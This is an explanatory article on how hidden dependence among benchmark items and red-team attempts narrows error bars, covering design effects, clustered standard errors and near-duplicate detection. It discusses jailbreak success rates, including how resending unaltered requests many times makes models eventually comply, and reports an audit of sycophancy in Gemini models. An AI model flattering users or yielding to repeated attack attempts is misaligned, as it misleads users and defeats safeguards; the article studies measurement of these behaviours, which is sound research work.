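# Detecting hidden dependence among benchmark items and red-team attempts

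## What it means for test items and attack attempts to be dependent

Developers and outside researchers test AI language models in two main ways. They ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the right answers, or they try to make it produce something it should refuse and count how often they succeed. Either test yields a percentage of a total, such as 1,000 questions or 1,000 attacks. Readers tend to trust the percentage more when the total is large, which is justified only if each result adds evidence of its own. Results that share an origin tend to come out alike, and statisticians call such results dependent. A test with 1,000 dependent results may provide no more information than one with 100 independent results, and sometimes much less.

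### Benchmarks, red teaming and random draws

A benchmark is a set of items, and an item is one question or task together with a rule for scoring the answer. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, includes questions about who discovered the first virus and what the inverse of a simple function is. A model's score is usually the plain average of its item scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the items as a draw from a far larger universe of questions that the benchmark's makers could have chosen. The score is then an estimate of the model's average over that universe, and it needs an error bar. An error bar is a range around the score, calculated so that about 95 of 100 such ranges, each from a fresh draw of items, would contain that average.

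Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of red teaming in which people or other models send prompts to the system, and a judge (a person, a word filter or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success. An attempt is one try at producing a prohibited output. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions in which twenty people made 82 attempts, with an average of 6.7 exchanges per attempt and 26 in the longest. The evaluators counted 52 of the 82 attempts as successes, an attack success rate (ASR) of 63%. Each person made about four attempts on average, and one person's attempts may well draw on the same idea. A group of items or attempts with a common origin is called a cluster.

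Both kinds of test involve chance because of how a model generates text, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe in *The Token Not Taken*. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. A higher setting of the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while at temperature zero the software takes the token with the top score. The random numbers come from a generator whose whole sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. The same seed, model, prompt, settings and numerical conditions therefore produce the same text.

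### Two tosses, and one toss written down twice

Two observations are independent when the outcome of one carries no information about the other. If you toss a coin twice, learning that the first toss came up heads leaves the odds on the second even. If you toss it once and write the result on two lines, you still have two entries, but anyone who reads the first already knows the second.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and copies each result onto ten lines. The 1,000 lines show the same share of heads as the 100 tosses, so the copying does not bias the estimate. But an analyst who treats the lines as 1,000 separate tosses will draw an error bar about a third as wide as it should be. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies the idea to language models. It treats several answers to one question as repeated measurements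 of a single unit, which the analyst should average before calculating an error bar.

Most evaluation data fall between separate coin tosses and copies of a single toss. For example, two questions about the same passage are related but not copies of each other. The usual measure of this dependence is the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same cluster. It is 0 for separate tosses and 1 for copies of the same toss.

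### Dependence that ability explains

Some dependence between items is harmless because it comes from the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Strong models get most items right and weak models get most wrong, so a model that passed item 7 is a little more likely to pass item 8, even if one is about viruses and the other about algebra. That link disappears once the model's ability is known. If we already know that a model passes 80% of items of this sort, its success on item 7 doesn't help predict its result on item 8.

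Local dependence is the correlation between results that remains after accounting for each model's overall ability. Suppose items 7 and 8 both require the same obscure fact. If two models are equally able but only one knows the fact, that model will pass both items and the other will fail both. *AI Cartography* (2026) points out that formatting quirks can also cause local dependence, since models that have trouble with a certain answer format will fail every item that uses it.

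It is hard to say in general how much dependence remains after accounting for ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation between the subtasks of BBH, a collection of reasoning tests, from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is a rough stand-in for ability, so some of the remaining correlation probably still reflects ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) estimates ability directly and measures the correlations that remain between individual pairs of items. These average close to zero, and only about 1% of pairs on the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag exceed a commonly used threshold. The paper attributes their dependence to shared templates or topics.

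A low share of dependent pairs is less reassuring than it looks, because it can occur even when every item belongs to a cluster. In a benchmark of 1,000 items from 100 templates, ten from each, only 0.9% of all pairs share a template.

### Three routes to dependence

The simplest source of dependence is a shared template. A writer takes one word problem, say about a shop that sells 12 pens at 3 dollars each, and makes ten items by changing the goods and the numbers. A model that identifies the problem as multiplication will probably pass all ten, while one that misreads the wording will fail all ten. The variants are also similarly difficult, so if a benchmark happens to include a few hard templates, models lose points on whole groups of items at once.

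*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation within a rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models, so the full set gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Adding variants hardly improves precision in such a case. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has 100 templates of school mathematics questions with 20 variants each. Going from 10 variants to 20 cut the standard error by 3%, and adding any number beyond that could cut it by at most another 3.4%. Attack prompts also come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

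Repeated runs can also be dependent. If a tester sends one prompt to a model a hundred times at temperature zero with the same seed, no random draw takes place, so the seed has no effect, as *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) notes of its own runs. The tester should expect the same text each time, which is almost exactly the case of the copied coin toss. Small differences in computer arithmetic can still change the output. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed prompt at temperature zero gave a different continuation from the 58th token on when the software processed it in a batch of eight identical prompts, while three other batch arrangements reproduced the original. Such differences occasionally make the outputs vary, but they are a poor substitute for new random draws.

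Training data can also make test items dependent. Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test items or close copies of them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) defines the direct form as training data that contain both the items and their answers. This typically happens when a web crawl collects a public benchmark. Items in the same file tend to enter the training data together. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when asked to solve problem 66 of the programming benchmark HumanEval, answered it and then went on to problems 67 through 70 in test-set order. If that model passes all five, the passes may reflect one event, the copying of a file. Contamination also tends to raise the score, which a shared template or a repeated run does not do by itself, so a wider error bar would not correct the problem.

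### What one attempt counts as

We have to decide what counts as one result before we can judge whether results are independent, and red teaming allows several definitions. In a hypothetical exercise with 20 harmful requests, two testers take ten requests each and write five prompts per request, taking the earlier prompts into account each time. A program then sends each of the 100 prompts to the model ten times and collects 1,000 responses, of which 60 contain prohibited output.

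| Unit | What one of them is | With a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | one text from the model | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |
| Prompt | one exact wording sent to the model | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Request | one harmful goal, however worded | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Run | one pass of the program through all prompts | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Campaign | one tester's connected series of prompts | 2 of 2 | 100% |

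Every row describes the same log, and a report could print any of the five percentages as its attack success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often go wrong here. The name suggests a share of attacks, they write, but the figure is usually the share of goals that the attacker met, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. Their main example is a 2023 comparison in which one attack procedure scored 89% and another 31% against the same model. The first procedure collected 392 responses for each request and kept the most promising one for the judge, while the second submitted a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence of which procedure is better.

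Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain repetition. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on that model, under a different judge. The difference in judges means the figures can't establish which approach is stronger, but they make it doubtful that the sophisticated methods score high because of their sophistication. The labels are also unreliable, since the team found "Top-1" used for at least two different calculations.

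An attack's success rate can differ widely depending on whether it counts requests or responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 unchanged requests to a model 100 times and reported a success rate of 50% when a second language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the responses. This rate is the share of requests with at least one successful response, so it could result from as few as 25 successes among the 5,000 responses, or 0.5%. They therefore ask evaluators to state whether a rate counts responses or goals with at least one success.

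Some developers now report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the second figure the "break rate". In several domains, including cyber, attempts seldom succeeded, but a persistent automated search still succeeded at least once in most scenarios. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the model much harder to break.

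The choice of unit also determines how many independent trials there are. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. This rule is strict, and Kaur does not measure how strongly such probes depend on one another. But counting them as a hundred separate trials is harder to justify.

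### Narrow error bars and incomplete lists

Hidden dependence causes two problems. The first is that it can make the usual error bar too narrow. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and had a small model answer them. The score typically differed from its true value by 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual error bar was about 13.5 points wide from end to end in both cases, and it contained the true score in 99% of the draws from 100 templates but only 51% of the draws from 10.

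A common origin does not always matter so much. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the typical error only from 7.1 points to 9.0. Evaluators therefore have to measure the strength of the dependence case by case. Statisticians quantify its effect with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the average.

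These errors affect published conclusions. Anthropic reports that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks, enough to turn one model's apparent lead over another into a tie. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, treats 8,830 responses as independent although they answer only 350 distinct prompts. The paper calculates that these responses carry as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, so its error bars were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects held when the data were reanalyzed by prompt.

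Dependence among attack attempts also limits the coverage of a red team's list of failures. Coverage is the share of a system's possible failures that the tests have exposed, counting each failure once. A log of 1,000 attempts can have low coverage if 950 of them reword the same five ideas. The sixty successes in it may all expose the same weakness, and the long stretches without a success mostly show that those five ideas don't work elsewhere.

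Kaur compared the texts of AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries, and the two collections partly overlapped. The queries came from ordinary use, as Kaur concedes, so the comparison does not show how well the collections match what real attackers send.

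Statistical correction for dependence can fix the error bar, but it doesn't broaden the set of items or attempts. A tester who samples a hundred new responses to one request can better estimate how often that request succeeds, but learns nothing about requests that nobody thought of. Some red teams look only for examples of failure and don't measure rates, a practice that Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt from their criticism. These teams have no error bars to correct, but they can still mistake many versions of one finding for a broad search.

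## How dependence widens the error bars

How much wider an error bar should be depends on the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. Both affect the variance of the score, which is the average squared distance between the score and its mean over many fresh draws of items. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and the usual 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, a distance called the half-width.

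### The variance of an average

The variance of the sum of two scores is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. Covariance measures whether two scores tend to fall on the same side of their means. It is zero for independent scores, and for two scores with the same variance σ² it equals their correlation times σ². The sum of two such scores therefore has variance 2σ² if they are independent and 4σ² if they always agree.

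A benchmark with n items works the same way, except that its score is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

Var(average) = (1/n²) × [sum of the n variances + sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs]

In ordered pairs, items 7 and 8 count once in each order, which replaces the "twice" above. Now suppose that the items come in clusters of m, that scores from different clusters are independent, and that any two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. Each item has m − 1 partners in its own cluster. That makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρσ², and every other pair contributes nothing:

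Var(average) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term before the last bracket, σ²/n, is the variance for n independent items. The bracket is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The error bar grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect, because it depends on the standard error, which is the square root of the variance.

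If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering doesn't widen the error bars. If ρ is 1, all the items in a cluster give the same result, so the design effect is m and the effective sample size is n/m, the number of clusters. A negative ρ makes the score more precise than independent items would. This can happen, for instance, when every passage comes with one easy question and one hard one.

The correlation ρ is also the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters rather than between items within a cluster. If a model scores much higher on some passages than on others, ρ is high.

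### A worked example

A model scores 60% on a hypothetical reading test with 500 items, ten on each of 50 passages. Each item is marked right or wrong, so the variance σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Treating the items as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of ±4.3 points.

Suppose ρ is 0.3. The variance in accuracy between passages is then 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, and its square root is 0.27, so the model's accuracy on a single passage typically differs from 60% by about 27 points. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which reduces the effective sample size to 500/3.7, or about 135. The half-width of the error bar grows by a factor of √3.7, to 8.3 points. The error bar therefore runs from about 52% to 68%, instead of from about 56% to 64%.

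If the test makers add another 500 items, they will gain more precision by writing them about new passages than about the old ones. Ten more questions on each old passage would raise the effective sample size only to 149, with a half-width of 7.9 points. Fifty new passages with ten questions each would instead double it to 270 and reduce the half-width to 5.8 points. However many questions they write about the original 50 passages, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

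Clusters of one item need no correction, whatever the value of ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people compare two models' answers to a prompt. Allowing for dependence within prompts left the variance almost unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000, because voters rarely reuse a prompt.

The simple formula assumes clusters of equal size. The average size is often a fair substitute, but large clusters raise the design effect more than small ones lower it. If half of the 50 passages had 18 questions and the other half had 2, the average would still be ten, but the design effect would be 5.6 instead of 3.7. The effective sample size also depends on the analysis. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 clustered rows that carried as much information about the median as 217 independent rows, but as much about the 95th percentile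 as 621 independent rows. ρ can also differ between models, so it would be a mistake to report one effective sample size for a whole benchmark.

Kaur adds that the formula corrects only a variance. Using the effective sample size in an exact formula for counts of successes is an approximation, and a doubtful one when successes are rare or absent.

### Miller's clustered standard error

Current practice in AI evaluation goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind the Anthropic summary. Miller did not invent the method, which social scientists had long used, but brought it to language model benchmarks at a time when most of them came without any error bars. The formula estimates the standard error directly from the scores, so the analyst needs neither a value for ρ nor clusters of equal size:

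SE(clustered) = √[ SE(naive)² + (1/n²) × Σ Σ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

The first term is the squared standard error for independent items, which is the observed variance of the scores divided by n. In the second term, s̄ is the model's average score, and sᵢ and sⱼ are its scores on two different items from the same cluster. The three sums run over all clusters, every item i in a cluster, and every other item j in that cluster. Each product is positive if the two scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides.

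In the reading test, a right answer lies 0.4 above the average and a wrong one 0.6 below it. A passage with ten right answers has 90 ordered pairs, each with a product of 0.16, and adds 14.4 to the sum. A passage with ten wrong answers adds 32.4. In a passage with six right and four wrong, the negative products from mixed pairs slightly outweigh the positive products from the other pairs, and the total is −2.4. Passages that are all right or all wrong raise the standard error, while passages with a share of right answers close to the test average lower it slightly.

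Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The design effects in the last column are the squares of the ratios.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
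| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |

The claim that clustered standard errors can exceed three times the naive ones comes from the DROP result. DROP is the most extreme of the three cases, and ignoring the passages on RACE-H would have understated the standard error only slightly. DROP has nearly three times as many items as RACE-H but provides less information for these models, with an effective sample size of about 1,030 against about 2,900 for RACE-H. The MGSM figure implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the value in the worked example is plausible.

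Many analysts use a statistical model instead of Miller's formula. The model gives each cluster a random shift that raises or lowers all its scores together, and estimates how large these shifts are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that the two approaches agree when every cluster has the same internal correlation. When some passages have highly redundant questions and others don't, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the simple model averages over the difference. The model can also fail without warning. In the first version of a simulation in the paper, it estimated zero clustering even though the right-or-wrong scores were weakly clustered. The final version therefore used Miller's formula at three levels of clustering, and the standard errors averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive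 ones.

Evaluation software now includes the correction. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, documents a clustered standard error. Inspect also uses a multiplier slightly larger than 1.96 for its error bars when there are few clusters, though the formulas become unreliable when there are very few. But the user has to name the variable that defines the clusters. An evaluator who keeps the default settings gets the naive standard error, and the software can't account for forty items coming from one template if nobody recorded it.

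### The Gemini audit

*The Granularity Gap* shows what the correction does to a finished study. The study scored flattery from 1 to 5. It ran each of 350 prompts on eight Gemini variants from three generations, under three sets of instructions. Including some re-runs, this produced about 25 responses per prompt.

The intraclass correlation by prompt was only 0.171, but with clusters of 25 responses it produces a design effect of 5.15, which reduces the 8,830 responses to an effective sample size of about 1,716. That is still well above the 350 prompts, because a prompt that draws flattery from one model often fails to do so with another model or another instruction. The published error bars were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, the square root of the design effect.

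The main finding held in a new test that compared the three generations within each prompt, which gave it 350 units instead of 8,830. Generation 2.5 was more sycophantic than generation 2.0, with an average score of 1.83 against 1.43, and generation 3.0 returned almost to the old level, at 1.48. Differences this large would still be very unlikely by chance (p was about 10⁻⁵³).

The correlation between flattery and untruthful answers rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 over the three generations. The audit's test of the difference between the first and last generations gave a very strong result, but that test assumes separate samples, and both generations had answered the same prompts. The test therefore overstated the evidence, according to the paper, which gives no corrected figure. This does not change the order of the three correlations.

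Even 1,716 may be too high, because the calculation treats all 350 prompts as independent. The author wrote ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had a language model produce the rest from them, so prompts from the same category may resemble each other.

### Comparing two models item by item

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If both models answered the same items, it wastes information to calculate a standard error for each and combine them as if the models had taken different tests. A hard item tends to lower both scores, so the effect of drawing many hard items by chance largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

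The better method is to calculate the difference between the two models on each item and to treat these differences as the data. If A and B are the two models' scores on an item, the variance of the average difference is

Var(average difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)] / n

The naive method leaves out the last term. Anthropic found that frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so the term is usually large. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new data.

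Suppose that a second model takes the invented reading test and scores 65% against the first model's 60%. Both models answer 253 items correctly and both fail 128. Only the first model is right on 47 items, and only the second on 72. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the second model leads by 5 points with a half-width of 6.0, so the models might be equal. Comparing them item by item reduces the half-width to 4.3, and the interval no longer includes zero. All the evidence about which model is better comes from the 119 items on which their results differ.

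Clustering still matters, but the relevant ρ is now the correlation between the *differences* on two items from one cluster. A passage that only one model understands raises this correlation because that model gains several items at once, while a passage that is hard for both models doesn't. Miller's formula still works if the analyst replaces the scores with the differences. If the differences in the reading test have a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the half-width goes back up to 5.9 points, making the lead uncertain again. With a ρ of 0.02, the half-width would be 4.6 points, which is too small to put the lead in doubt.

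*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this correlation on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. For nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the median ρ of the differences was 0.001. But subjects average about 859 questions, so even this tiny value gave a design effect of 1.88. For two pairs, the design effect reached 6.7 and 31.5 because one model's advantage lay mostly in particular subjects. At 31.5, the 12,000 questions give about as much information as 380 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that these individual estimates are rough because there are only 14 clusters.

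Applying the ordinary design effect to a comparison of models can make the error bars less accurate. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, has 2,400 responses with an intraclass correlation of 0.258 by prompt, which gives an effective sample size of 407. The paper widens its error bars when it compares languages, since each language has its own prompts, but not when it compares models. Every model answered every prompt, which makes that comparison more precise, so widening the error bars would be the wrong correction. Likewise, the factor of 2.3 fits the Gemini audit's overall averages but is probably too large for the comparison between generations, which all faced the same prompts.

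This works only if the analysis identifies the individual items. Mandujano Reyes compared six small language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, using a statistical model that at first included only the subject of each question. The standard error of a difference between two language models was 1.57 points, about as large as if they had been tested on separate questions. Adding a term for the individual question reduced the error to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from direct item-by-item comparison. Even with that term, testing all 15 pairs of language models can produce false positives. Five pairs seemed to differ, but only three still did after a standard correction for the number of tests.

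### Is a benchmark just a fixed list?

One objection to using sampling theory here is that nobody draws benchmark items at random. MMLU-Pro is a fixed list, every model answers the same questions, and the share a model gets right is a fact about that list. On this view, there is no larger population to estimate, so sampling theory does not apply.

The objection is right about some claims. If a company accepts a system only when it passes 475 of 500 agreed tests, the other tests it might have chosen are irrelevant. The same is true for a developer who wants to know whether an update broke any of 500 functions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of result benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

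Accuracy on a fixed list of questions can still need an error bar, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try. That error shrinks towards zero as the evaluator collects more answers to every question. Miller's paper gives a simple case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With 500 independent items and one answer each, the usual error bar has a half-width of 4.4 points. Ten separate answers per item reduce it to 1.1 points for the fixed list. For the wider population of questions, they reduce it only to 2.8 points, and no number of answers can bring it below 2.5, because the 500 questions are still a random sample. Like the choice of questions, the shared difficulty of a passage adds no error to a claim about the fixed list, because the passages would be the same every time.

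The objection fails when someone claims that a model is better at reading, or safer, or likely to do well on next year's version of the test. These claims are supposed to hold for questions the benchmark doesn't contain, so whoever makes one has to allow for the possibility that other passages would have favoured the other model. This distinction changes the outcome of some model comparisons. NIST's *New Report*, in which the US standards institute announced the work of Keller and colleagues, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

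Some claims fall in between, and the analyst must decide which parts of the benchmark count as a sample. Anthropic advises clustering by whatever was drawn as a unit, such as a passage. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro are a harder case because their status depends on the claim. If the claim is that one model knows more across these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the subjects are fixed and the design effect of 31.5 does not apply. If the claim is about academic knowledge in general, the subjects are a small sample, and a lead that comes from two or three of them is weak evidence.

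A stronger form of the objection accepts that people want to generalise but denies that the formulas justify it. Miller describes the population of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If a benchmark's makers picked questions that were easy to find or grade, the average over questions "like these" may be far from the average over questions that users ask, and no standard error measures that gap. This is a good reason to distrust broad claims from a single benchmark, but not to report a narrower error bar. The clustered standard error measures the random variation from sampling questions under a favourable assumption about how they were selected, and poor selection can only add to the uncertainty.

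## Finding shared prompts and templates from the text

Miller's formula requires the cluster each item belongs to, which many benchmarks and attack logs don't record. Analysts then have to recover the clusters from the text of the items. A strict text check matches only copies. Loosening it finds more items from the same cluster, but also more unrelated pairs that are merely on a similar subject.

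### Copies and near-copies

The strictest check is whether two texts are identical after normalisation, which removes trivial differences. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) converts text to lower case, replaces punctuation and symbols with spaces, and reduces each run of spaces to one. "What is 12+5?" and "what is 12 + 5" then both become "what is 12 5". But "What is 12 − 5?" does too, so an exact match can pair two different questions.

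Multiple-choice questions need extra care because duplicates may list the same options in a different order. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which draws on official examinations, sorts the options before comparing questions and finds 31,312 groups of duplicates. In another dataset, it first compared the letters of the correct answers and found 322 duplicates with apparently contradictory answers. Only one real contradiction remained after it compared the text of the answers instead.

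Edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, also detects lightly edited copies. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to teacher examinations and requires a similarity of at least 90 out of 100 to count as a match. In many years, more than 30% of the questions had also appeared in another year.

These checks miss most paraphrases. In *Agents-as-Peers*, twelve language models each wrote 35 questions, and the team kept all 420. Eleven questions came word for word from two or more models, leaving 22 surplus copies. One author then read the whole set and found 36 more groups of questions that posed the same task in different words and had the same answer. Six questions, for example, were versions of the puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Merging all the duplicates left 346 distinct tasks, so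 exact matching would have found only 22 of the 74 surplus questions.

The surplus was largest in reasoning, at 38%, and smallest in creative tasks, at 2%. Apparently the models reuse the same few classic puzzles. These counts depend on one reader's judgment, and another reader might have counted differently. Margalit and colleagues calculated their error bars as if the 420 questions were independent, and they acknowledge that this may make the bars too narrow.

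### Shingles and the FUSE check

A shingle is a short run of consecutive characters. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct shingles two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either text. With three-character shingles, "12pens" contains 12p, 2pe, pen and ens, and "15pens" contains 15p, 5pe, pen and ens. The texts share two of six shingles, so their similarity is 0.33. Scores range from 0 for texts with no shingles in common to 1 for identical texts.

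A fixed similarity threshold is stricter for short items. Changing one character in the middle of a text alters eight of its eight-character shingles, which lowers the similarity to about 0.92 for a 200-character text but to about 0.61 for a 40-character one.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used eight-character shingles to look for shared text among 200 queries from a test of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Of the 19,900 pairs, 155 had a similarity of at least 0.50. At a threshold of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, all of them from ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols. At that threshold, the 66 ProtocolQA queries fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. Exact matching would have found nothing, because no two queries were identical.

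Removing the 38 queries leaves 162 that are "effective-unique". Jin and colleagues conclude that error bars that treat all 200 queries as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor is probably too small if queries in the same group behave alike. Given the group sizes, there are 286 ordered pairs of queries from the same group, so the design effect for the average over all 200 queries is 1 + (286/200)ρ. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 82, and the error bars are too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The published factor of 1.11 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16. The number of groups would be the right sample size if the average counted each group once, but the main results in *FUSE* count each query once.

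The choice between these averages also affects the result. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to comply with 23.0% of the queries, or 28.4% when each group counts once. Both figures would follow if it failed to comply with 46 queries, none of them from a group with several members, since 46 is 23.0% of 200 queries and 28.4% of 162 groups. The paper says that duplication doesn't shift the averages in expectation, but this is true only if the repeated queries are typical of the rest.

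### Templates behind the names and numbers

Items from one template often differ only in names and numbers, so replacing these with general labels can reveal the template. *MultiCoNER* (2022), a dataset for training software to recognise names, does this with search queries. A program finds the names in each query and replaces them with their types, so "when did iphone come out" becomes "when did PRODUCT come out". It then groups identical results and counts them. If the program also replaces numbers, the ten word problems about a shop selling pens end up in one group, which can be used directly as a cluster.

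*MultiCoNER* uses the templates to write new queries, so it doesn't test whether they predict which items a model will fail together. It also discards queries where the program recognises no name. This is fine for generating data, but an audit has to keep them.

Masking also fails when the wording around the names varies. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, contains 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Some begin "In which year was the municipality of" and others "What year was the municipality of". Masking leaves these as two templates unless the analyst compares the masked texts by shingles instead of requiring an exact match.

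### Embeddings and their cutoffs

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Embeddings can therefore match paraphrases that share few words. Analysts usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

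There is no standard cutoff for calling two items duplicates. Haas and colleagues use 0.77, *Agents-as-Peers* uses 0.85, and *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses 0.90. Each uses a different embedding model, so the cutoffs are not comparable. The choice of cutoff matters even within one study. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined the tools in BFCL, a benchmark of how well models use software tools, and the share of near-duplicates fell from 16.7% at a cutoff of 0.70 to 2.7% at 0.90.

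A comparison set makes such figures easier to interpret. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compares the 520 requests in AdvBench with a same-sized sample of school math problems from GSM8K. At a cutoff of 0.85, about 11% of the AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems. The paper concludes that a model's response to one request in a group is enough to evaluate the whole group. This assumes that ρ is 1, which similar wording cannot establish.

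The location of the duplicates also matters. The tools in the public registry that *What a Random Draw* sampled had near-duplicates only within a single project, so clustering by project would account for all of them. In BFCL, 16.4 of the 16.7 percentage points of overlap came from pairs in separate tasks, so clustering by task would miss nearly all of it.

Checking where items came from can uncover more related items than comparing their text. SimpleQA began with 4,326 questions, and Haas and colleagues first kept only one question for each source web page, which removed 1,231. They then removed 224 more by comparing embeddings and another 207 by comparing words, with rare words given more weight. Because the source check ran first, its count includes some questions that the text checks would have caught. But two questions about one page can be worded so differently that no text check would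 reliably connect them.

### The Hopkins statistic

The Hopkins statistic measures how strongly a whole set of items clusters, without a cutoff. The analyst picks some items at random and measures the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour. The analyst then scatters the same number of random points over the space and measures the distance u from each point to the nearest item. The statistic is

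H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

If the items are spread at random, the two sums are about equal and H is close to 0.5. If the items form tight clusters, each item has a close neighbour, while most random points land in empty space. The w distances are then much smaller than the u distances, and H approaches 1. Values well below 0.5 mean that the items are more evenly spaced than they would be by chance.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) calculates H from the embeddings of 15 prompt sets. Four come from garak, a scanner that runs collections of attack prompts against a model.

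| Set | Prompts | Hopkins statistic |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, world history | 268 | 0.896 |
| garak, latent injection | 64 | 0.880 |
| garak, repeat | 36 | 0.814 |
| garak, ANSI escape | 58 | 0.756 |
| garak, JavaScript | 64 | 0.726 |
| GSM8K | 8,792 | 0.707 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 100 | 0.662 |
| HarmBench, standard | 200 | 0.632 |
| MMLU, US foreign policy | 116 | 0.620 |
| MMLU, college biology | 165 | 0.617 |
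| HarmBench, copyright | 100 | 0.609 |

All 15 sets scored above 0.6, which Llewellyn and colleagues, who work at the Alan Turing Institute, read as consistent evidence of clustering.

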